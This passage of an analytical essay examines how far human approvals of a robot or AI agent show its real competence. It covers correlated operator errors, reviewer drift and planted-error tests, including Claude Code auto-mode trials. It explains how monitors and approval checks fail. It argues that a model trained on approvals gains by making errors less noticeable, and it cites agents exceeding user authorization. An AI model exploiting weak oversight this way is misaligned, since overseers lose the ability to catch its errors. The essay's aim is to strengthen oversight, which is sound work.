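Two differences make the robot's position better than this suggests. A mild assumption rules out reversal, the label swapping that also affects comparisons between operators. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) requires only that one specified annotator be better than chance. This assumption excludes the last line of the table and the anti-greedy pair, but it doesn't show whether an operator is careless or faultless.

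The more important difference is that someone can often check a robot's competence against facts about the world, such as whether the door opened. Armstrong and Mindermann can't compare an inferred goal with the real one, because a person's goals are in their head. The impossibility therefore holds when verdicts are the only evidence, and outside evidence such as planted errors can overcome it. It applies in full only where "acceptable" means nothing more than what the operator would want.

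### What independence adds

Operators A, B and C, whose errors are independent, seem to be a counterexample, since the Dawid-Skene model recovered a competence of 0.80 from their verdicts alone.

But those verdicts have other explanations. Suppose that 80% of the robot's plans look tidy on the screen, that the operators respond only to tidiness, and that tidy plans are no more likely to be acceptable than untidy ones. If A approves 95% of tidy plans and 20% of untidy ones, and B and C likewise apply their old rates to tidy and untidy plans, the eight counts will be the same. Every operator's J is now zero and the robot's competence could be anything, yet the model's estimate is still 0.80, which is the share of tidy plans.

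A fourth operator makes it possible to test the Dawid-Skene model's fit, but the test won't expose this mistake. Given a proposal's tidiness, the operators' errors are independent, so the model fits perfectly however many operators there are. It separates the proposals into two groups correctly but mislabels them "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Even when the groups do correspond to quality, a good fit may not determine the operators' error rates. Subtil and colleagues cite Albert and Dodd's finding that models with different assumptions about how tests' errors are related can fit the same data equally well and still give different accuracy estimates.

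Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove the general result for panels of language models that classify text. If the judges' errors can be related in any way, every value of c from 0 to 1 fits any set of verdicts, because the verdicts may have nothing to do with the truth. Assuming that better items get at least as many favorable verdicts as worse ones doesn't narrow the range. They also show that if a method always reports an interval for c, and the interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time whatever the judges are like, the method must report the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time, however much data it has.

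It is usually reasonable to assume that operators respond to quality, since judging it is their job. But this assumption is supported by knowledge of the operators and the task, and collecting more verdicts doesn't strengthen it.

### Reporting a range

The robot can report every value of c that fits both the data and assumptions it can defend, rather than a single estimate or none. Economists call this partial identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, describes starting with weak assumptions that most people would accept and then showing what each stronger one adds. Stronger assumptions narrow the range, but fewer people have reason to believe them. Manski also rejects using Occam's razor to pick one explanation from the range, and knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more often true.

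For approvals, the range follows from the approval equation, solved for competence:

c = (a − f)/(s − f)

With a = 0.97 and s = 1, this gives 0.97 when f is 0 and 0.07/0.10 = 0.70 when f is 0.9. It falls steadily in between, so if all we know is that f is at most 0.9, competence lies between 0.70 and 0.97. The lower end depends heavily on the limit we can set on f:

| Highest possible f | Lowest possible catch rate | Lowest possible c |
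|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.97 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.94 |
| 0.80 | 20% | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.40 |
| 0.97 | 3% | 0 |

Learning that an operator catches at least half of the bad actions is almost as good as learning that they catch all of them. A drop in the catch rate from 10% to 5% would be hard to notice in someone's work, but it lowers the guaranteed competence by 30 points. To show that c is at least 0.90, the robot needs evidence that its operator catches at least 30% of bad actions, which is much easier to establish than the operator's exact error rates.

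The lower limits hold even if s is below 1. Chen and colleagues prove that competence is at least (a − f)/(1 − f) for any s, with f at its highest possible value, and that no higher guarantee is possible without further assumptions. Only the upper limit changes, rising from 0.97 to 0.99 if the operator may reject up to 2% of good actions. The robot therefore does not need an accurate value of s for safety.

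Limits on one good operator's error rates can also replace the assumption of independence. Suppose outside evidence shows that A approves at least 95% of good actions and at most 20% of bad ones. A's approval rate of 0.80 then means the robot's competence is between 0.75 and 0.84, however A's errors are related to anyone else's. If similar limits for B gave a range that didn't overlap with this one, at least one of the assumed limits would be wrong. Recording who gave each verdict also helps. When Chen and colleagues used three language models to label toxic text, limits on each model's accuracy gave a range about half as wide as limits on the number of votes.

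Manski's treatment of missing data shows how little feedback might reveal about the robot's competence, even if the robot could see which proposals its operator reads. If the operator reads 15% of proposals, judges those perfectly and approves the rest unread, a 3% rejection rate means that a fifth of the proposals they read are bad. The other 85% could all be good or all be bad, so the robot's competence could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.97. Assuming that the unread proposals are like the read ones gives 0.80. This estimate would be right if the operator chose what to read at random, but too low if they chose proposals that looked risky. Manski considers such assumptions rarely credible outside well-run experiments.

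### Ranges for medical tests

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an established one that also makes mistakes. Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, derives the narrowest possible ranges for the new test's error rates, given those of the established test. One application is BinaxNOW, a rapid antigen test for COVID-19 that the manufacturer compared with a laboratory PCR test.

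The manufacturer's study included 460 people tested within a week of their first symptoms. PCR was positive for 117 of them, and the antigen test missed 18 of these, or 15.4%. But PCR misses infections too. Based on published estimates, Obradović assumes that it finds 90% of them and never gives a false positive. The rest is bookkeeping:

1. If 117 people are 90% of the infected, there were 130 infections and PCR missed 13.
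2. The antigen test found 99 of the 117 infections that PCR found. It was also positive for 5 of the people whom PCR had cleared. Between none and all of these 5 were among the 13 missed infections.
3. The antigen test therefore found between 99 and 104 of the 130 infections, and missed between 20% and 23.9%.

The published 15.4% is outside this range, which is narrow because few people had a negative PCR and a positive antigen test. But the range leaves out sampling error and depends on the 90% figure. If PCR misses more infections than that figure implies, the antigen test probably misses more too.

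Obradović can sometimes narrow the range further by assuming that the tests tend to make the same mistakes. Both use swabs from the same place, so when PCR misses an infection because there was no virus on the swab, the antigen test will probably miss it too. In another study, of 877 people without symptoms, this assumption narrows the range for the miss rate from 28.8–38.1% to 33.1–38.1%. A similar assumption may be reasonable for operators who share a camera feed. For them, it is easier to believe than independence, which is close to its opposite.

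The same reasoning applies when we compare a trainee with a senior operator. Suppose the senior makes 10 mistakes in 100 proposals and the trainee disagrees with the senior 10 times. If the disagreements are exactly the senior's mistakes, the trainee is perfect. If they all fall elsewhere, the trainee has made 20 mistakes, the senior's 10 and another 10. If we treated the senior as infallible, we would count 10 mistakes for the trainee either way, and we could not discover that the trainee was the better judge in the first case.

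These calculations all need at least approximate error rates for the established test or the senior operator. Obradović acknowledges the apparent circularity of always needing one test to measure another. Ways out include comparing several tests under other assumptions and using information that arrives later, such as autopsies or patients' responses to treatment. For a robot, finding the dropped crate would provide such information.

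### How modest can the assumptions be?

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what people want and what counts as reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few simple ones will be enough to make inference possible.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this hope. They trained a neural network to imitate a person's planner, then searched for the rewards that would make it reproduce the person's behavior. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. That assumption still allows the reversed explanation, so they also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the machine knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

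The twelve people were simulated agents that moved around small grids with rewards on some squares. Some were shortsighted, overconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards, and half of them also had random noise in their choices. The score is the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner would earn if it pursued the inferred rewards, averaged over all twelve agents.

| Method | Share of maximum reward |
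|---|---|
| Assume the person is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann choice | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a rational one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner, with known rewards for some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner from no particular starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the planner scores higher than either fixed assumption, but only if the search starts near a rational planner or uses known rewards. With neither of these modest assumptions, the score falls to almost nothing, as expected from the impossibility result.

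Despite the results in the table, Shah and colleagues conclude that the precision lost by planning with a neural network outweighs the benefit of learning biases. When they replaced the network with an exact rational planner, the score for a perfectly rational agent rose to 98%. The exact planner also did better than the learned ones on all five biased agents without noise, even though it wrongly assumed they were rational. That conclusion seems too harsh, since the exact planner scored only about 9% on two of the noisy agents and averaged 72% overall. In any case, the agents were simulated, and real people may have biases that change from task to task.

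Assuming that people are close to rational is a stronger assumption for approvals than for everyday actions. Someone who walks across a room to fetch something is probably close to rational, and assuming so tells us a lot about what they want. But assuming that an operator is close to rational means assuming that they catch nearly all bad actions, and how many they catch is what the robot needs to find out. A method that starts by assuming a faultless operator will never revise that estimate, just as ordinary EM doesn't when each proposal gets only one verdict.

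Known rewards correspond to proposals whose quality someone has established independently, and assuming that some rewards are known is much easier to defend. The experiment used many of them, with known rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. But Shah and colleagues had to fit a whole planner, whereas a lower limit on competence requires only an upper limit on f.

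## Whether operators' errors are independent and stable

An upper limit on f is useful only while it holds. The Dawid-Skene model also assumes that people's behavior is constant, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes, and that their errors are independent. Both assumptions can fail for people who supervise a robot, and the robot may then look better than it is.

### Operators who lapse together

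Suppose a robot makes 10,000 proposals, of which 2,000 are bad, and three operators judge all of them. The operators never reject a good action. Each is busy half the time and approves everything unread while busy, but catches 80% of bad actions the rest of the time. Each operator therefore catches 40% of bad actions overall and approves 92% of all proposals. The table compares a team whose members are busy at unrelated times with one whose members are all busy at once, perhaps because the same alarm distracts them.

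| Operators who reject the proposal | Busy at unrelated times | Busy at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,432 | 9,008 |
| One | 864 | 96 |
| Two | 576 | 384 |
| All three | 128 | 512 |

Three operators who are busy at the same time look like a better team than three whose busy periods are unrelated. Any two of them agree on 96.8% of proposals, compared with 90.4% in the other team, and all three reject the same action four times as often.

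For the team with unrelated busy periods, the Dawid-Skene model correctly estimates a competence of 0.80 and catch rates of 40%. For the team that is busy together, it estimates a competence of 0.90 and catch rates of 80%, because three independent operators with those catch rates would produce the same counts if the robot's competence were 0.90. The 1,000 bad actions that came up in busy periods each got three approvals, so the model counts them as good. It estimates that 8 of the 9,008 unanimously approved actions are bad, but the actual number is 1,008.

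A shared interface or training course has the same effect if it keeps everyone from noticing half of the bad actions. A fourth operator with the same problem would not expose the mistake, as in the example of operators who respond only to tidiness. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, describe residual correlation plots as a common check. These plots compare how strongly each pair of raters agrees with how strongly the fitted model predicts they will, so they would not reveal the mistake either. The times of the verdicts might reveal the busy periods, because those contain no rejections, but an interface that hides a fault would produce no such pattern.

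### Dependence between medical tests

Medical researchers can measure dependence directly when they know who has the disease. *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (Hudak, Welton and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 studies of two ultrasound signs of Down syndrome, a short thigh bone and a short upper arm bone. A chromosome test had established the true diagnoses. In one study of 45 affected infants, both signs were present in 20, both were absent in 23, and only one was present in 2.

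The usual measure of such dependence is the odds ratio, which is 1 when two tests err independently. Here it was about 61 among affected infants and 22 among unaffected ones. Each sign alone detects about 35% of cases. Checking for either sign would detect 58% if their errors were independent, but only an estimated 41% after allowing for dependence. A second operator who watches the same screen as the first may add as little.

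Hudak and colleagues also studied two tests for strep throat, a score based mostly on symptoms and a rapid antigen test. Any dependence between them was weak, and assuming independence raised the estimated share of cases that at least one test detects only from 95.6% to 96.8%. The two tests rely on quite different evidence, so for a robot it may be better to give a second operator different information, such as force-sensor readings, than to add a third operator watching the same camera feed.

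When nobody knows the true diagnoses, errors shared by some tests can distort the accuracy estimate for a test that doesn't share them. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated 500 patients who each took four similar blood tests and one unrelated test, and repeated this 1,000 times. When the blood tests tended to miss the same infections, a model that assumed independence underestimated the unrelated test's specificity, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 8% of the time.

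This is probably because the model relies on agreement among the four blood tests. If the unrelated test finds an infection that they all missed, the model tends to count that result as a false alarm. Similarly, an operator who stops the robot for a fault that four colleagues have all learned to overlook would seem to be stopping it needlessly.

Keddie and colleagues largely fixed this problem by giving each infected patient a hidden trait that made all four blood tests more or less likely to detect the infection. The intervals then contained the true value 97% of the time, and including the trait when it wasn't needed reduced precision by at most 2%. However, they had to specify in advance which tests shared their errors. They also found that wrongly assuming independence was still much better than treating the unrelated test as perfect, which produced intervals for the blood tests' specificity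 that never contained the true value.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even operators with independent errors can become less reliable over time. One possible cause is the low-prevalence effect, which could make them more lenient as the robot improves. Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, asked students to look for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit and other objects. The students knew how common tools would be, and learned after each display whether they had been right. These are the results for 97 students when nobody was filming them:

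| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 2.7% | 3.63 |
| 10% | 19.0% | 0.4% | 3.40 |
| 2% | 33.4% | 0.1% | 3.45 |

Sensitivity hardly changed, so the extra misses came mainly from greater reluctance to report a tool. Filming the students lowered the miss rate at 2% only slightly, from 33.4% to 30.7%.

If a tool stands for a bad action, the rows of the table correspond to robots with a competence of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.98. As competence rises from 0.90 to 0.98, bad actions drop by four fifths, from 100 to 20 per 1,000 proposals. But the number that the operator approves drops only from 19 to 7, because f rises from 0.19 to 0.33.

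The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues shows that this result is typical. The criterion shift was 1.80 (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), while the effect on sensitivity was only 0.13, with an interval that includes zero. These effects are in units of the spread between people, not of d′, so they don't translate directly into miss rates. In the reviewed studies, making targets rarer raised the miss rate from about 10% to 30–40%. The shift was not reliably smaller for radiologists and airport screeners than for novices, so professional experience may not protect operators from it.

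Telling people after every trial whether they were right was associated with a large further criterion shift, of 0.97. In a test of spotting road hazards, the low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback. Without feedback, the effect can reverse when people sort items into categories, because they start to count more borderline items as members of the rare category.

Whether a robot's operators get such feedback depends on the task. If a door opens right after the operator approves, each success confirms that approving was correct, and the operator may become more lenient. If a badly packed crate breaks a week later in another building, the operator learns little from the approval. Laboratory results with constant feedback probably overstate the effect in such cases.

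The catch rate can also fall without any change in the operator if the robot improves by eliminating its obvious errors first. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023) illustrates this kind of drift with a rule for distinguishing cats from dogs by their tails. The rule is useless when all the animals have tails but becomes informative when tailless dogs become more common.

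Suppose that 150 of every 1,000 actions a robot takes are obviously bad and 50 are subtly bad, and the operator catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. The overall catch rate is 70%, and 60 bad actions get through. If the robot stops making obvious errors, its competence rises from 0.80 to 0.95, but the catch rate falls to 10% and 45 bad actions still get through. Using the old 70% catch rate would then give an estimated competence of 0.993.

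### Approval rates that rise without improvement

Now suppose that competence doesn't change at all. The operator never rejects a good action, but gradually becomes more lenient:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| f | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Approval rate | 0.966 | 0.99 |
| Bad actions approved per 1,000 proposals | 166 | 190 |

A robot that counts rejections as its errors would conclude that its error rate has fallen from 3.4% to 1%, although more bad actions are getting through. Measuring the operator once at the start doesn't prevent this mistake. If the robot keeps using the initial value of f, 0.83, its corrected estimate of competence rises from 0.80 to 0.94. The approval rate would also be 0.99 if the robot had really improved to 0.94 and the operator hadn't changed.

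The low-prevalence effect might contribute to such a drift even though the robot's errors aren't becoming rarer. At the start, the operator notices only 34 of the 200 bad actions in every 1,000 proposals, and could easily come to believe that errors are rare. This is speculative for approvals, but Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which people reported targets more readily after false feedback exaggerated how many they had missed, so how common people expect errors to be seems to matter.

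Drift also interferes with comparisons between operators. Suppose 20% of the robot's actions are bad throughout, and two operators each catch 80% of them in spring and 20% in autumn. They never reject a good action, and their errors are independent within each season. Dividing the product of their rejection rates by the rate at which both reject then gives the correct 20% in each season. Pooling the two seasons gives about 15%, because both operators were strict in spring and lenient in autumn, which makes their errors correlated over the whole record.

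### How much people drift

The evidence on labelers is mixed. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) followed paid workers who each completed more than 100 tasks and found that their accuracy changed very little over their time working. But it judged accuracy by comparing each worker with the majority, so it could have missed a drift that affected everyone.

Other data show large differences over shorter periods, which may not show up in a worker's yearly average. In *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (2024), workers' accuracy on a single set of tasks sometimes differed from their overall accuracy by more than 0.5, although some sets may have been harder. For two workers with over 50,000 labels each, accuracy on nearby task sets was moderately correlated (above 0.3), which suggests that part of the variation is gradual enough to track.

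In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) identified nine people who passed the attention checks in an image-labeling task but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of their session to the second. Attention checks can therefore miss a decline in accuracy, though these nine cases don't show how common such declines are.

Drift can also make the robot look less competent. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity in reading mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning, which means they raised more false alarms. An operator who changed in the same way would reject more good actions.

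### Models that follow a changing operator

The simplest way to allow for drift is to estimate s and f from recent verdicts only. A short record reflects the operator's current behavior but contains less data. In the earlier example with operators A, B and C, the competence estimate had a standard error of about 0.076 after 1,000 shared proposals. Using only the latest 250 would double it to about 0.15, so a robot with this team could not detect a moderate change that happened within a few hundred proposals.

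*A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (2016) tracks labelers' error rates as their answers come in. It notes that these rates can change because labelers learn with practice, their knowledge goes out of date, the material changes, or new people replace old ones. In *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd*, Tu, Yu and colleagues (2019) add each worker's changing attention to a probabilistic model. They use an extended version of EM to estimate the true answers and each worker's quality together, and they also estimate how many tasks best suit each worker. Methods that compare workers' answers can adapt to one person's drift if the others remain stable, but they can miss a decline that everyone shares because the workers still agree with one another.

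Mou and colleagues use outside evidence instead. Their system either classifies each case itself or passes it to a human expert, and a recurrent neural network tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right. They tested it on images with simulated experts whose accuracy changed over time as that of three real annotators had. Compared with a version that ignored time, the system raised accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7% and from 93.9% to 94.8%. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, but with only 200 answers from each annotator, the smallest gain could have been chance.

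Most of the improvement came from what the system learned in training about when each expert tends to be less accurate. Withholding all later information about the expert's correctness reduced performance by at most 0.36 percentage points, though that information was more useful when the expert departed from the usual pattern. But training the system requires the correct answers, which a robot with only approvals does not have. Mou and colleagues also point out that a system that rarely consults its expert can't detect when the expert recovers. A robot that has almost stopped asking for approval would have the same problem.

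### Automatic approval and interruptions

Operators may also approve more because they have changed how they supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who have used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with every action automatically approved in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, this share is over 40%. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

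Anthropic interprets experienced users' more frequent automatic approvals and interruptions as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible for software, where users can run tests and undo most changes. People who approve every step also have less reason to interrupt, since they can refuse a step before it happens. Still, automatic approval could be a sign of carelessness. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more sceptical reading, that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often.

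The interruption rate depends on both how many errors the agent makes and how many the user catches, so it can't show on its own whether the catch rate changes with experience. If 10% of turns contain an error and new users catch half of those errors, they interrupt 5% of turns. If experienced users give the agent harder work, where 30% of turns contain an error, and catch only 30% of those errors, they interrupt 9% of turns, nearly twice as many, despite the lower catch rate. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks.

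Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In others, users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

Anthropic's internal data give somewhat better evidence of real improvement. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Less careful supervision could explain the drop in interventions, but not the higher success rate. The evidence is limited because Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

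No operator judges an automatically approved action, so a robot should leave such actions out when it estimates its competence. For example, a robot might have a competence of 0.80 and an operator who, when reviewing actions, approves all the good ones and catches half of the bad ones. If automatic approvals are counted as ordinary ones, the approval rate rises from 0.92 to 0.94 when their share of actions rises from 20% to 40%. This error is easy to avoid because the robot has a record of which setting was on, but it has no record of when an operator presses "approve" without looking.

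### When robots learn from approvals

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents gradually makes people worse at it. Users who face many requests in a row stop reading them closely, and those who rarely do the work themselves lose the skill they need to judge it. If developers then treat their approvals as evidence of success, training can favor confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve. Users then look even less closely, and their approvals become even less informative.

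This feedback loop is a prediction, but the approval equation shows how the incentive could arise. When s is 1, raising competence by one percentage point raises the approval rate by 1 − f points. Raising f by one point, by making errors harder to notice, raises the approval rate by 1 − c points. A robot trained on approvals therefore gains more from making its errors less noticeable than from making fewer of them whenever f is greater than c. At a competence of 0.80 and an f of 0.83, the gains are 0.17 points for better actions and 0.20 for less noticeable errors. With a more lenient operator, whose f is 0.95, the gain from better actions falls to 0.05 points, while the gain from less noticeable errors stays at 0.20.

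Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent's user has to authorize actions while a long plan is running. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. In visual search, professionals and novices shift their criteria in similar ways, which gives some support to this pessimism but doesn't show how operators' catch rates change over months of supervising a robot.

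Mitchell and colleagues suggest several warning signs in an operator's record. They interpret a declining rate of disagreement as growing acquiescence, but an improving robot would produce the same decline. Shorter reviews at a constant approval rate are also ambiguous, since people get faster with practice. Reviews that take no longer when the robot's actions become more complex are more worrying. Even then, the record shows only how long the operator looked, while a missed planted error shows directly that the operator approved a bad action.

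## Testing the operator with planted errors and outcomes

Planted errors and the outcomes of actions are useful because they provide evidence from outside the record of verdicts. Someone other than the operator decides beforehand that a planted proposal is bad. If the robot drops a crate, that is evidence against the robot, regardless of who approved the grip.

### From planted errors to competence

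If an operator approves 85 of 100 planted errors, f is about 0.85. With a = 0.97 and s = 1, the approval equation in the form c = (a − f)/(s − f) then gives a competence of 0.80 for the robot. The tally used to calculate a has to exclude the planted proposals, because the robot didn't make them. Planting proposals known to be good would measure s in the same way. Without that measurement, setting s to 1 is the cautious choice.

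The estimate is only as good as the measurement of f. If f changes slightly, c changes by −(s − a)/(s − f)² times as much. Because s − a equals (1 − c)·(s − f), this simplifies to

change in c = −(1 − c)/(s − f) × change in f

The denominator, J, is close to zero for an operator who approves nearly everything, so a tiny error in f causes a large error in c. The table below shows this effect at an approval rate of 0.97 with s = 1, ignoring the sampling error in a.

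| Catch rate | c | Error in c per point of error in f | Standard error of c after 100 planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.12 points | 0.006 |
| 15% | 0.80 | 1.3 points | 0.05 |
| 6% | 0.50 | 8.3 points | 0.20 |
| 3% | 0 | 33 points | 0.57 |

A standard error of 0.05 requires about 90 planted errors for the operator who catches 15% of bad actions and about 1,600 for the one who catches 6%. Planting 1,600 errors in one person's work is impractical, so the correction fails for operators who approve almost automatically. A short test is still worth running on them, because it shows that their approvals can't support any estimate of the robot's competence.

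Good operators are much easier to confirm. An operator who catches 40 of 100 planted errors very probably has a true catch rate of at least 30%, which at this approval rate guarantees that the robot's competence is at least 0.90.

### A trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran a test of this kind before it changed the default setting of Claude Code in August 2026. Under the new default, called auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

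Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow from the totals:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

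Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. The commands that the classifier missed were therefore harder for people to catch too, and adding the tester's verdict to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so 13.6% is an average across testers. One tester in seven may read every prompt while the others read none, or every tester may read one prompt in seven. A robot with one operator has to distinguish between these cases, which requires testing that operator repeatedly.

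The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the approval rate stayed at 97% and testers rejected nothing needlessly, those figures would imply a competence of 0.82 early and 0.40 later. Part of the fall may come from differences between people, since testers who click through quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. But tests with planted errors at airports have also shown a decline. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research center for airport security, describes a study in which baggage screeners' detection rate for prohibited items fell by 2% after ten minutes of heavy workload, then faster as the shift went on.

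Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had a commercial interest in the result. It published the trial to justify the new default, and the same article promotes auto mode as a way to get more work done. The test also suited the classifier, which is meant to block destructive and irreversible commands. A less obvious command might have narrowed the gap, though a gap of 75 percentage points could shrink a lot and still be large.

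### Why the two figures don't combine

Putting the trial's catch rate of 13.6% and the approval rate of 97% into the formula gives a competence of 0.78, which would mean that more than a fifth of the commands Claude Code asks permission to run are unacceptable. This estimate is not credible because it combines an approval rate from real users at work with a catch rate from paid testers who faced an artificial command.

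The testers may have been careless because they had no project of their own to lose, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Real users also refuse harmless commands, perhaps because they have changed their minds, so some of the 3% of rejections are not caught errors.

The commands in the trial also differ from those in real use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes mistakes in which an agent goes further than its user intended. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it prepared to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Whether such an action is acceptable depends on what the user wanted. Real users know this, unlike hired testers, so they may catch more of these errors than the trial suggests. They may also catch fewer, because the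 command looks like an ordinary part of the job.

The classifier's own results show how much the choice of test cases matters. These are its miss rates, some of them for different versions, on four sets of bad actions:

| Test cases | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Planted commands in the August trial | 11% |
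| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized | 17% |

Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted its attacks into records of real coding sessions and kept some of the attacks secret from Anthropic, so that Anthropic could not tune the classifier to them. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic and calls the 17% "the honest number". The 17% rests on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Those cases also came only from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so actions that nobody noticed are missing. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, used tasks where the extent of the user's permission is unclear. It found a miss rate well above the reported one, largely because the classifier does not check some file edits.

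These differences hardly affect the estimate of competence when the reviewer discriminates well. Suppose the classifier approves 99% of an agent's actions, and 99.6% of the harmless ones, as it did in Anthropic's test on real traffic. Then c is 0.994 if the classifier misses 5.7% of bad actions, and 0.993 if it misses 17%. For human reviewers, changing the catch rate from 17% to 5% changed c by 0.42. A classifier is also easy to test on a thousand planted errors, because repeated testing doesn't cause fatigue.

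### Prompts and plans

Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so approval rates differ greatly between kinds of proposal even within the same product.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is likely, since a plan comes up once and a session can bring dozens of prompts, but the figures don't prove it. Plans may be worse than commands, and people may reject an acceptable plan because they want a different one. If users never rejected acceptable plans, the competence of the agent's plans could be at most 0.61. In either case, an f measured on permission prompts can't be used to judge plans, so a robot that asks for both kinds of approval needs planted errors of both kinds.

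The 97% acceptance rate covers only the prompts that people still see. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and about half of the active users of the command-line version have written rules that approve certain commands in advance. In March, Anthropic put the acceptance rate at 93%. The rise to 97% could reflect a better agent, more lenient users, or more of the contentious commands bypassing the prompt.

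### Lessons from airport security

Airports have used planted errors for many years. Threat image projection adds a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Many countries require it, and it is meant to improve detection and to identify screeners who miss too much. The idea is older than baggage screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors by the psychologist Donald Broadbent.

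A robot's operator could take the same kind of test, but a planted error has to look like a real one. Riz à Porta and colleagues had screeners rate a representative sample of projected images, and found visible artifacts in 24% and unrealistic scenarios in 26%. An operator who learns to recognize fakes will seem more careful than they are. If an operator rejects 24% of the planted errors because they recognize them as fakes, but catches only 15% of the rest, the measured catch rate is 35%. At an approval rate of 0.97, the robot's competence then appears to be 0.92 when it is really 0.80.

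The difficulty of the planted items matters as much as their realism. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of threat items that represent what screeners have to find. It also recommends accounting for how hard each item is, the angle from which it appears, what lies on top of it and how cluttered the bag is. Otherwise a screener who happened to get easy images would look better than a colleague who got harder ones. Each screener's results should also be pooled over time, according to the study, because a few images give little information about one person.

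Building such a library is the difficult part for a robot. Airport security can at least list the objects it forbids, but a robot's developers can plant only the errors they think of, and they have probably already tried to remove those. If they don't think of blocked fire doors, the test won't reveal that an operator overlooks them too. Developers could partly address this by planting copies of mistakes the robot has made that were revealed by accidents or inspections, although this again favors errors that people notice.

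### Tests that change the operator

Planted errors also increase the share of bad actions the operator sees, which may weaken the low-prevalence effect. The operator would then catch more of the robot's real errors, but the detection rate measured this way would overstate the rate without planted errors.

In the first of four experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among L-like shapes. The T was present in 10% of 250 displays, and nobody told the students whether they had been right. In one condition, the experimenters added 50 displays with feedback. For about half of the students, these were "probes" scattered through the session, all of which contained a T. The others got them in one block, in which half of the displays contained a T. Both versions improved detection in the ordinary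 displays without a noticeable rise in false alarms.

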